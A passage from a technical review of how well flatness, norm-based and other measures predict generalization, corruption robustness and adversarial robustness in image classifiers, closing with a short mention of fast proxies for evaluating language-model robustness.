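Accuracy did not consistently rise or fall with sharpness. On CIFAR-10, Mason-Williams and colleagues varied the size of the perturbation SAM uses. The best size gave 83.5% accuracy and a Fisher–Rao norm, a measure of sharpness, of 8.7, compared with a norm of 0.03 without SAM. Doubling that size raised the norm to 14.8 but lowered accuracy to 62.9%. With a very small perturbation, the networks were flatter than those trained without SAM and slightly more accurate, at 73.3%.

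Mason-Williams and colleagues interpret sharpness as a sign of how complex the network's learned function is. To support this, they trained small networks to separate two concentric rings of points, varying the gap between the rings. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but those trained on narrower gaps reached sharper minima.

Much of the difference on CIFAR-10 may have a simpler explanation. The unregularized networks may look flat mainly because they are so confident on their training images, as Walter and colleagues' formula for the last layer implies. All networks within a comparison trained for the same number of passes, so they ended at different training losses. Without regularization, the average loss was about 0.0001, which corresponds to a probability of 99.99% for the correct class. With augmentation and SAM, the networks misclassified about 2.3% of the training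 images, each with a loss of at least 0.69. Their average loss was therefore at least 0.016, more than 150 times higher.

Another of their experiments supports this explanation. Networks trained on completely random labels had a relative flatness of 47, not far above the 35 for correct labels and far below the 2,903 for augmentation. A network that has learned random labels does no better than chance on new images, yet by relative flatness alone it would look preferable to a network with 88.6% accuracy. The Fisher–Rao norm rose steeply with random labels, to 283, but the researchers computed it with the correct labels, on which these networks have a high loss.

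### An audit for small changes to training

Zhang and Louis's finding that the learning rate can reverse the path norm's trend comes from a broader audit. They keep the architecture and data fixed, change one training choice, and check whether a measure changes far more than test error does. They repeat this check as the training set grows, as training continues after the network fits every image, and as the data become harder.

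When ResNet-50 continued training on FashionMNIST, the optimizer determined how the path norm changed. With SGD and momentum, the norm was near 500 when the network first fitted all the training images, then slowly fell. With Adam at the same learning rate, it rose from about 0.01 to 1 over the run and kept rising after the network fitted the images, probably because Adam continues to enlarge the class scores after they give the right answers. Test error stayed in a similar range.

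Replacing some labels with random ones makes the data harder. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm fell as more labels became random, but at a learning rate of 0.1 it rose. Taken separately, these two experiments would lead to opposite conclusions about how the path norm reflects difficult data.

Part of the audit does not rely on test error staying roughly the same, because the predictions are provably identical. In some networks with normalization layers, multiplying all the trainable weights by a positive number changes nothing in the output. Zhang and Louis prove that for such networks, training with a fixed learning rate $\eta_0$ and weight decay is equivalent to training with a suitable changing weight decay and the growing learning rate

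$$\tilde{\eta}_t = \eta_0\,\alpha^{-2t-1}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \tilde{\theta}_t = \alpha^{-t}\,\theta_t,$$

where $\theta_t$ and $\tilde{\theta}_t$ are the weights after $t$ steps of the two runs and $\alpha$ is slightly below 1. With $\alpha = 0.9995$, the weights are about 150 times larger after 10,000 steps, and the sum of their squares is about 22,000 times larger. In an experiment on MNIST, path norms and PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude as the growth rate increased, while test error hardly changed.

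To compare measures, Zhang and Louis calculate an instability score. They take all pairs of networks $r$ and $s$ whose test errors differ by at most one percentage point and compute

$$\text{median}\;\big|\ln C_r - \ln C_s\big|,$$

where $C$ is the measure. They trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST with seven learning rates, two optimizers, two stopping rules and eight seeds. The table converts their median scores into the factor by which a measure typically differs between two networks with nearly equal test error.

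| Measure | Typical factor |
|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1 |
| PAC-Bayes bound with adaptive noise, distance from zero | 1.1 |
| Inverse output margin | 1.2 |
| Adaptive average flatness, $1/\sigma'$ | 1.3 |
| PAC-Bayes bound, distance from zero | 1.7 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from initialization | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | about $10^{28}$ |

The score is useful as a warning, but it does not rank measures fairly, because taking the square root of a measure halves its score without changing how it orders networks. The very large factor for spectral norms therefore comes partly from multiplying the norms of many layers. The score also does not show how much a measure differs between networks with clearly different test errors. The number of weights is perfectly stable because training does not change it, and Zhang and Louis say that stability is necessary but not sufficient.

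Networks with nearly equal test error can also behave differently, as Le and Cao's MNIST networks did. This score would rate a measure that differed between those networks as unstable, even though the measure might be correctly predicting their certified robustness. The part of the audit that uses networks with identical predictions does not have this problem.

### The function-space alternative

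Zhang and Louis prefer a bound that depends on functions rather than weights. Suppose we give an architecture random weights, without any training. Let $P$ be the probability that the resulting function happens to classify all $n$ training examples correctly. For two classes, a function drawn at random from those that fit the training data then has a test error $\varepsilon$ that satisfies

$$-\ln(1-\varepsilon) < \frac{\ln(1/P) + \ln n + \ln(1/\delta) + \ln(1/\gamma)}{n-1},$$

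where $\delta$ and $\gamma$ are small allowed probabilities of failure. If random weights often produce functions that fit the data, $P$ is relatively large and the bound is low.

For 10,000 examples, $P = e^{-1000}$ and failure probabilities of 5%, the bound is 9.7%. If the architecture gave every possible labelling the same probability, $P$ would be $2^{-10{,}000}$ and the bound would be 50%, no better than guessing. These probabilities are too small to estimate by sampling weights, so the researchers estimate $P$ with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes infinitely wide networks.

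The bound correctly ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 by difficulty and rose as labels became more random. Zhang and Louis also shuffled the pixels of MNIST images. Applying the same shuffle to every image makes no difference to a fully connected network, and the bound stayed at 0.142 with test error at about 3%. Shuffling training and test images differently made the task impossible, and the bound rose to 0.532. With these differing shuffles, the path norm for ResNet-50 ranged from 0.016 to 3,375 depending on the optimizer and stopping rule.

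However, the bound does not use the trained network. It is the same for every learning rate, optimizer and batch size, so it cannot rank networks that differ only in training and would tie on most of the comparisons in the 2019 grid. It also cannot reflect what a finite network gains by learning new features during training, and its guarantee applies to a randomly drawn function rather than the network someone plans to use. It can still help explain why one dataset is harder than another.

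One objection to the audit is that a good measure should respond to the choice of optimizer, because optimizers change which function a network learns. Zhang and Louis agree, but argue that the measure should then change with test error and stay the same when only the scale of the weights changes.

### The case for flatness

Flatness worked within one recipe for ResNets on CIFAR-10, even though sharpness failed across recipes. Relative flatness has the strongest theoretical support. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti, 2026) describes the argument, which Petzka and colleagues developed in 2021. It splits a network into a feature extractor and a classifier. If small changes to the features do not change the correct label, a classifier that tolerates such changes should also classify new examples well.

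Taleghani and colleagues derive an exact formula for the curvature with respect to the final filters in convolutional networks that average each feature over the image before classifying it. The formula multiplies the sum over class probabilities in Walter and colleagues' formula by the squared length of the averaged filter input. They combine this curvature with the filter weights and report that the resulting measure correlates strongly with generalization. Comparisons between models with different training losses need the same caution as those of Mason-Williams and colleagues.

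A 2025 experiment examined flatness in grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training data and only much later begins to generalize. Penalizing flatness delayed generalization, which suggests that flatness is a cause of generalization and not just a correlate. The penalty used an upper bound on relative flatness. Opazo found that this bound can become arbitrarily large when the same vector is added to the weights of every class in the last layer, even though this leaves all probabilities unchanged. The penalty can therefore push two networks with identical predictions in different directions. In Opazo's own CIFAR-10 experiments, such penalties suppressed generalization substantially and reversibly, but the evidence that they delayed it specifically after memorization was less consistent.

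Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, argue that augmentation produces flat minima and that flatness makes models robust to corrupted and attacked images. They start from the premise that a small change to the weights has about the same effect on the output as some small change to the image. If a weight change alters the output by at most 10 times its length, and an image change alters it by at least 2 times its length in the directions that matter, then an image change of length 0.5 can reproduce the effect of any weight change of length 0.1. Training on all images within 0.5 of the originals should therefore also keep the loss low for all weights within 0.1 of the trained ones.

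Their theorem compares only the sharpest perfect solution with augmentation to the sharpest one without it, so a particular network trained without augmentation could still be flatter than one trained with it.

In experiments with one wide residual architecture on CIFAR-10, the augmentations that produced images close to the originals gave flatter minima and fewer errors on corrupted images. AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of an image, lowered worst-case sharpness from 10.3 to 7.4 and the error on CIFAR-10-C from 30.5% to 15.2%. StyleAug, which changes an image's style and produces no close copies, raised sharpness to 19.8 and left the error at 30.5%. But augmentation may again be a common cause of both the flatter minima and the lower error, since it can improve accuracy on corrupted images directly.

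In the published figures for the baseline and five augmentations, the tau between CIFAR-10-C error and each of the three flatness measures ranges from 0.20 to 0.47. With only six results, an unrelated measure would reach 0.47 or more about one time in seven. PixMix had the lowest error, 10.6%, but two other augmentations had lower worst-case sharpness.

Yoo and Yoon found that augmentation often flattens minima, while Mason-Williams and colleagues found that it sharpens them. The two studies used different augmentations and different measures. Yoo and Yoon deliberately chose measures that cover a neighbourhood of the weights rather than curvature at a single point, which relative flatness uses. Cheng and colleagues' results also favoured measures based on large disturbances over those based on curvature at the minimum.

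The link to adversarial robustness is much weaker. Under PGD with a limit on the change to each pixel, all of Yoo and Yoon's CIFAR-10 networks misclassified at least 98% of images, with or without augmentation. With a limit on the total length of the change, PixMix reduced the error from 77.7% to 65.2% on CIFAR-10 but raised it from 57.9% to 63.6% on Tiny-ImageNet.

Opazo's correction of Walter and colleagues' robustness guarantee shows what flatness leaves out. Let $g$ be the length of the loss gradient with respect to the last layer's input features, and $D$ the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. The loss is then certain to rise by no more than $\epsilon$ if the features move by less than

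$$\rho = \frac{2\epsilon}{g + \sqrt{g^2 + D^2\epsilon/2}}.$$

For small $\epsilon$, the corrected radius is approximately $\epsilon/g$, so the gradient matters far more than the curvature unless the gradient is nearly zero. In Opazo's counterexample, $g$ is 0.231 and $D$ is 0.693. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the corrected radius is 0.00043, while the original guarantee gave 0.030, about 70 times too large.

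A guarantee for images also requires a limit on how quickly the features change with the pixels, which flatness in the last layer does not provide. The corrected bound can also be loose. On trained CIFAR-10 networks, it was typically within 4% of the true rise in loss for tiny feature changes but 38 times too high for changes of 1%.

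## Whether one measure can serve all three outcomes

One measure can predict generalization, corrupted-data accuracy and resistance to attacks only if the three outcomes rank networks in similar orders. If two outcomes have a correlation of $r$ with each other, no measure can have a correlation above

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

with both of them. The limit is 0.87 for $r = 0.5$ and 0.71 for $r = 0$. For three outcomes that are all unrelated, it is 0.58.

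Studies of how the outcomes relate mostly use accuracy on clean test images instead of the generalization gap. This substitution makes little difference for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. Among ordinarily trained networks, the outcomes tend to improve together, because a more accurate network usually does better on altered images too. The outcomes are much less correlated when the population includes adversarially trained networks or when researchers control for clean accuracy.

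### Correlations within 172 pairs of datasets

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) made the broadest comparison, in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet on other image datasets, producing more than 31,000 networks. They varied the learning rate, training length, augmentation and number of training images, and trained either all the weights or only the last layer.

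The 36 datasets form ten tasks. Datasets in the same task share classes but contain different images, such as photographs, sketches and clip art of the same objects. Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned each network on one dataset and tested it on new images from that dataset, on corrupted and attacked copies of them, and on the other datasets in the task. This gave 172 pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar dataset. Accuracy on the unfamiliar dataset, or shifted accuracy, is a fourth outcome. Researchers often use corruptions and attacks as stand-ins for it.

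For every pair of datasets, they computed Spearman's rank correlation between two metrics across all the networks. They then averaged the correlations so that each task counted equally:

$$\text{score}(A,B) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10} \frac{1}{|T_t|}\sum_{i \in T_t} \text{corr}_i(A,B),$$

where $T_t$ is the set of dataset pairs in task $t$.

Because some datasets are harder than others, pooling all the networks before measuring the correlation could produce a misleading result, an example of Simpson's paradox. Both accuracies would be high on easy pairs and low on hard ones, so they would look correlated even if they were unrelated within every pair.

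The average can still hide differences between pairs. On some pairs, shifted accuracy rose steadily with clean accuracy. On others, networks with nearly the same clean accuracy had very different shifted accuracies, every network failed on the unfamiliar dataset, or the two accuracies had no visible relationship. Wenzel and colleagues never saw shifted accuracy fall systematically as clean accuracy rose.

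They also ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that account for many correlated ones. A single factor captured most of the variation in clean, corrupted and adversarial error, but explaining error on unfamiliar datasets also required a separate factor. For these networks, one measure could therefore plausibly serve all three outcomes. However, the fine-tuning options did not include adversarial training, the most direct way to change adversarial error without improving clean accuracy.

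Among the metrics computed on the familiar dataset, clean error predicted shifted error best, with an average correlation of 0.49. Error on corrupted images was nearly as predictive, at 0.44. Adversarial error was a weaker predictor, although it correlated highly with error on corrupted images. Calibration error did not predict shifted error overall. Its correlation was strongly positive on one task and strongly negative on another. Error on a third, held-out dataset from the same task predicted shifted error better than any of these metrics.

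### Subtracting what clean accuracy predicts

Corrupted error correlated with clean error at 0.68, so its score of 0.44 may only reflect clean accuracy. To check this, Wenzel and colleagues fitted a line that predicts shifted error from clean error in each pair of datasets, and correlated every metric with the part the line left unexplained. The score for corrupted error dropped from 0.44 to 0.01. (This procedure adjusts the outcome but not the metric, which lowers scores for metrics that track clean error. At a correlation of 0.68 that costs only about a quarter of the score, so it cannot explain the drop.)

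Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had used a similar adjustment on 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions. They define the effective robustness of a network $f$ as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is clean accuracy, $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the altered or shifted images, and $\beta$ is the accuracy one would expect from clean accuracy alone. They estimate $\beta$ from 78 networks that had no special training for robustness, by fitting a straight line after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

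A measure's success can disappear after this step. For example, suppose ordinary networks lose 30 points of accuracy on corrupted images, so $\beta$ is clean accuracy minus 30, and a measure gives four new networks the values 1 to 4.

| Network | Measure | Clean accuracy | Expected corrupted-data accuracy | Actual corrupted-data accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 65% | 35% | 34% | −1 |
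| B | 2 | 70% | 40% | 42% | +2 |
| C | 3 | 75% | 45% | 43% | −2 |
| D | 4 | 80% | 50% | 51% | +1 |

The measure ranks the networks in the same order as their accuracy on corrupted data, so Kendall's tau is 1. Its ranking agrees with effective robustness on three pairs of networks and disagrees on the other three, so tau is 0. The measure therefore only identifies the more accurate networks, which a single pass over the clean test images would also have done.

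*CNS-Bench* (2025) tests classifiers under gradually increasing changes to images. Larger networks lost less accuracy under these changes. But in one family of vision transformers, the correlation between size and accuracy on the changed images became −0.358 after controlling for clean accuracy.

Taori and colleagues asked whether robustness to artificial changes predicts robustness to natural ones. Across the networks outside the baseline group, effective robustness on corrupted images had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected in the same way as the original ImageNet test set. The drop in accuracy under PGD had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Noise may partly explain these weak correlations, because the accurate networks that stood out on ImageNetV2 gained only one or two points, and accuracy on its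 10,000 images has a standard error of nearly half a point.

A network can have high effective robustness and still be worse to use. Taori and colleagues also calculated relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the altered images that the special training produces. In a test that counted the worst result among nearly identical video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their relative robustness was −8.5 points. Their accuracy fell less than expected, but it was much lower to begin with.

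The adjustment also depends on the baseline. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it and more accurate ones improve quickly, so a single line does not fit the relationship between clean accuracy and ImageNet-A accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make clean and shifted accuracy negatively correlated. A baseline from networks trained on clean data would then give the wrong expected value for shifted accuracy.

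Adjusting for clean accuracy matters when deciding whether a measure adds information beyond clean accuracy or describes robustness as something separate from it. Someone who only wants the network that performs best in fog doesn't need the adjustment.

### Resistance to attacks and to corruptions

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 publicly available ImageNet networks, including adversarially trained ones, and found less agreement between the outcomes than Wenzel and colleagues had. It measured robustness as accuracy on altered images divided by clean accuracy. Robustness to the FGSM and PGD attacks had no significant rank correlation with robustness to corruptions or with accuracy on drawings and other unfamiliar images. This contradicts two other studies, and Hesse and colleagues note that prior work used fewer and older networks.

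Dividing by clean accuracy only partly removes its influence. In the example above, the expected ratio rises from 0.54 for network A to 0.63 for network D, even though neither expected value includes any special robustness.

A group of related networks may also have weakened the correlation. Hesse and colleagues included 19 architectures trained with each of three modern recipes, 57 networks in all. Compared with standard training, the longest recipe raised relative accuracy under attack from 0.12 to 0.47 but lowered relative accuracy on corrupted images from 0.50 to 0.06. The other two recipes had similar effects. Hesse and colleagues suggest that these recipes move the decision boundary away from the training images but fit the network too closely to the style of those images. Gradient masking could also explain part of the gain under attack, because the recipes involve no adversarial training.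 However, results with AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions across the study as a whole.

A network trained to handle corruptions can have almost no robustness to adversarial attacks. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists one such CIFAR-10 network with 96.6% accuracy on clean images and 83.5% on shifted and corrupted images, but only 1.0% under attack. The network with the highest accuracy under attack in the same table, 70.8%, has 93.3% accuracy on clean images and 76.0% on shifted and corrupted images. No single measure could rank these two networks correctly both for attacks and for shifted and corrupted images.

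The main analysis by Li and colleagues covers 706 networks trained to resist attacks, of which they collected 187 and trained the rest. They attacked both the original test images and images that were corrupted or came from other sources. Robust accuracy on the original images predicted robust accuracy on the changed ones almost perfectly. For CIFAR-10, the fitted lines were

$$R_{\text{natural}} = 0.64R - 6.30, \qquad R_{\text{corrupted}} = 0.79R - 4.16,$$

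with $R^2$ values of 0.99 and 0.98. A network with 60% robust accuracy would have about 32% on images from other sources and 43% on corrupted images. If the trend held all the way to perfect robustness on the original images, the average over both kinds of change would be only 66%.

Clean accuracy did not predict robust accuracy on the changed images for CIFAR-10, and predicted it only weakly for ImageNet. So even within this population, a measure would need to predict both how accurate a network is and how well it resists attacks, which are largely separate.

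Some good networks don't follow the near-perfect fit. One had 61% robust accuracy on the original images but lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, while the average network lost 9. Correlations for noise, fog and contrast also weakened when Li and colleagues excluded the poorer networks. The high $R^2$ values are therefore little help in choosing between two of the best networks.

### Biases and frequency measures

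Some proposed explanations of robustness concern what a network looks at in a picture. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested three of them on 48 networks that all have the ResNet-50 architecture but differ in training:

- Shape bias comes from pictures whose shape and texture belong to different classes, such as a bear with the surface of a clock. It is the share of correct answers that follow the shape.
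- Frequency bias is accuracy on pictures reduced to coarse structure (low frequencies) or fine detail (high frequencies), divided by clean accuracy.
- The critical band is the range of detail sizes at which added noise disrupts recognition.

None of the biases predicted all the outcomes. Networks that could use some fine detail tended to do better on clean images, corrupted images and drawings, but worse under PGD attacks. A narrow critical band was also associated with higher accuracy on clean and corrupted data and lower robust accuracy. Shape bias had a strong negative correlation with clean accuracy, contrary to the hope that networks that see more like humans would generalize better.

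The networks with adversarial training often followed a different trend from the rest. A wider critical band was associated with higher robust accuracy among them, but with lower robust accuracy among the other networks. In the adversarially trained group, robust accuracy rose and then fell as shape bias increased, and was highest when shape and texture mattered about equally. These networks shared the same training hyperparameters apart from the attack settings, so Gavrikov and Keuper could not tell whether the trends would hold for adversarial training in general.

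*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a similar problem with scores for how closely networks resemble human vision. The average score correlated only weakly with robust accuracy. The correlation varied widely among individual scores, and at medium and large attack budgets it was often negative for those based on human behaviour.

Frequency measures can also reverse direction between groups of networks. In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) gradually replaced the phases of one image with those of another. Phases are the part of an image's frequency description that determines where edges fall, so they carry most of what people recognize. The phase measure records how abruptly a network's predictions change during the replacement. The table gives the $R^2$ of this measure and two older ones for accuracy on three test sets. The first number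 in each cell is for 33 versions of CLIP, and the second is for 33 other ImageNet networks.

| Measure | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.94 / 1.00 | 0.31 / 0.60 | 0.68 / 0.65 |
| Jacobian norm | 0.42 / 0.00 | 0.73 / 0.01 | 0.62 / 0.04 |
| Phase measure | 0.71 / 0.42 | 0.93 / 0.36 | 0.73 / 0.26 |

On ImageNet-R, the phase measure was by far the best of the three for CLIP networks. Smoother predictions were associated with higher accuracy in CLIP networks but lower accuracy in the others. The Jacobian norm, which tracked the generalization gap in Novak and colleagues' fully connected networks, explained almost nothing outside the CLIP group.

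Results on CIFAR-10 varied as much. For networks trained without augmentation, clean accuracy explained 98% of the variance in accuracy on brightened images but only 23% under Gaussian noise, where more accurate networks did worse. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues conclude that no known metric consistently best explains robustness to such shifts. They think a single property such as flatness can reasonably explain ordinary generalization, but that is doubtful too, because sharpness has failed to predict it across training recipes.

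### Collected and purpose-trained networks

Collected networks are the ones people use, and they include architectures and amounts of training data that few research groups have the resources to reproduce. But a common cause may explain a correlation among them, as with the RobustBench networks. Purpose-trained networks allow fair comparisons of one choice at a time, but they are usually smaller and cover a narrower range of methods. Sets of purpose-trained networks can still be large. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100,000 networks from 26 training methods and found that a network that improves on one kind of shift tends to improve on others.

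The relation between clean accuracy and adversarial robustness can reverse between the two kinds of population. Hesse and colleagues found a positive correlation across their 326 collected networks. When they compared 11 adversarially trained networks with ordinary versions of the same architectures, the adversarially trained networks were much more robust, but their average clean accuracy was 74% instead of 82%. *VanillaBench* (2026) confirms that adversarially trained networks have substantially lower clean accuracy than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. A measure that predicts both outcomes well in the collection could therefore mispredict one of them when someone switches to adversarial training.

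Collections also contain many relatives, such as several sizes from one research group or one network fine-tuned in different ways. Relatives tend to resemble each other in both the measure and the outcome, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated networks. If $n$ networks form families of $m$, and family membership accounts for a share $q_x$ of the variance in the measure and $q_y$ of that in the outcome, then the number of independent networks that would give equally precise evidence about an unrelated measure is about

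$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,q_x q_y}.$$

For 100 networks in families of ten, with both shares at 0.9, the effective sample size is 12. A correlation must then exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.20 for 100 unrelated networks.

The 33 versions of CLIP are an extreme case. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues made them by blending the weights of three original networks with the weights of their fine-tuned versions in different proportions. Almost any two quantities that change steadily with the blending proportion will correlate strongly, which may explain much of the phase measure's $R^2$ of 0.93. Kim and colleagues' check on RobustBench has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

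Removing the most closely related networks is a partial remedy. In an additional test, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) excludes three RobustBench networks that build on the weights of others in the study, leaving 17. But three of these 17 are still different sizes of one architecture from a single paper. Researchers can also count each family of networks once or, as Kim and colleagues did, compute correlations within one architecture.

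Networks trained specifically for a study can also share starting weights. Each of Wenzel and colleagues' networks started from one of nine sets of pre-trained weights, so their evidence is much stronger about fine-tuning than about architecture. They warn that differences in pre-training probably affect their architecture results.

### Cheap robustness estimates for language models

Recent work on language models has looked for quick estimates of one outcome rather than a measure that serves several. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) compared quick estimates of attack success with a compute-intensive set of tests on 33 openly available models. The best estimates reached a linear correlation of 0.87 and a rank correlation of 0.94 with the full results. These estimates are small-scale tests of the outcome itself, which makes prediction easier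 than it would be from properties of the weights or the training data. All the models had fewer than about ten billion parameters, and many were variants of the same few base models, so the number of independent comparisons is well below 33.
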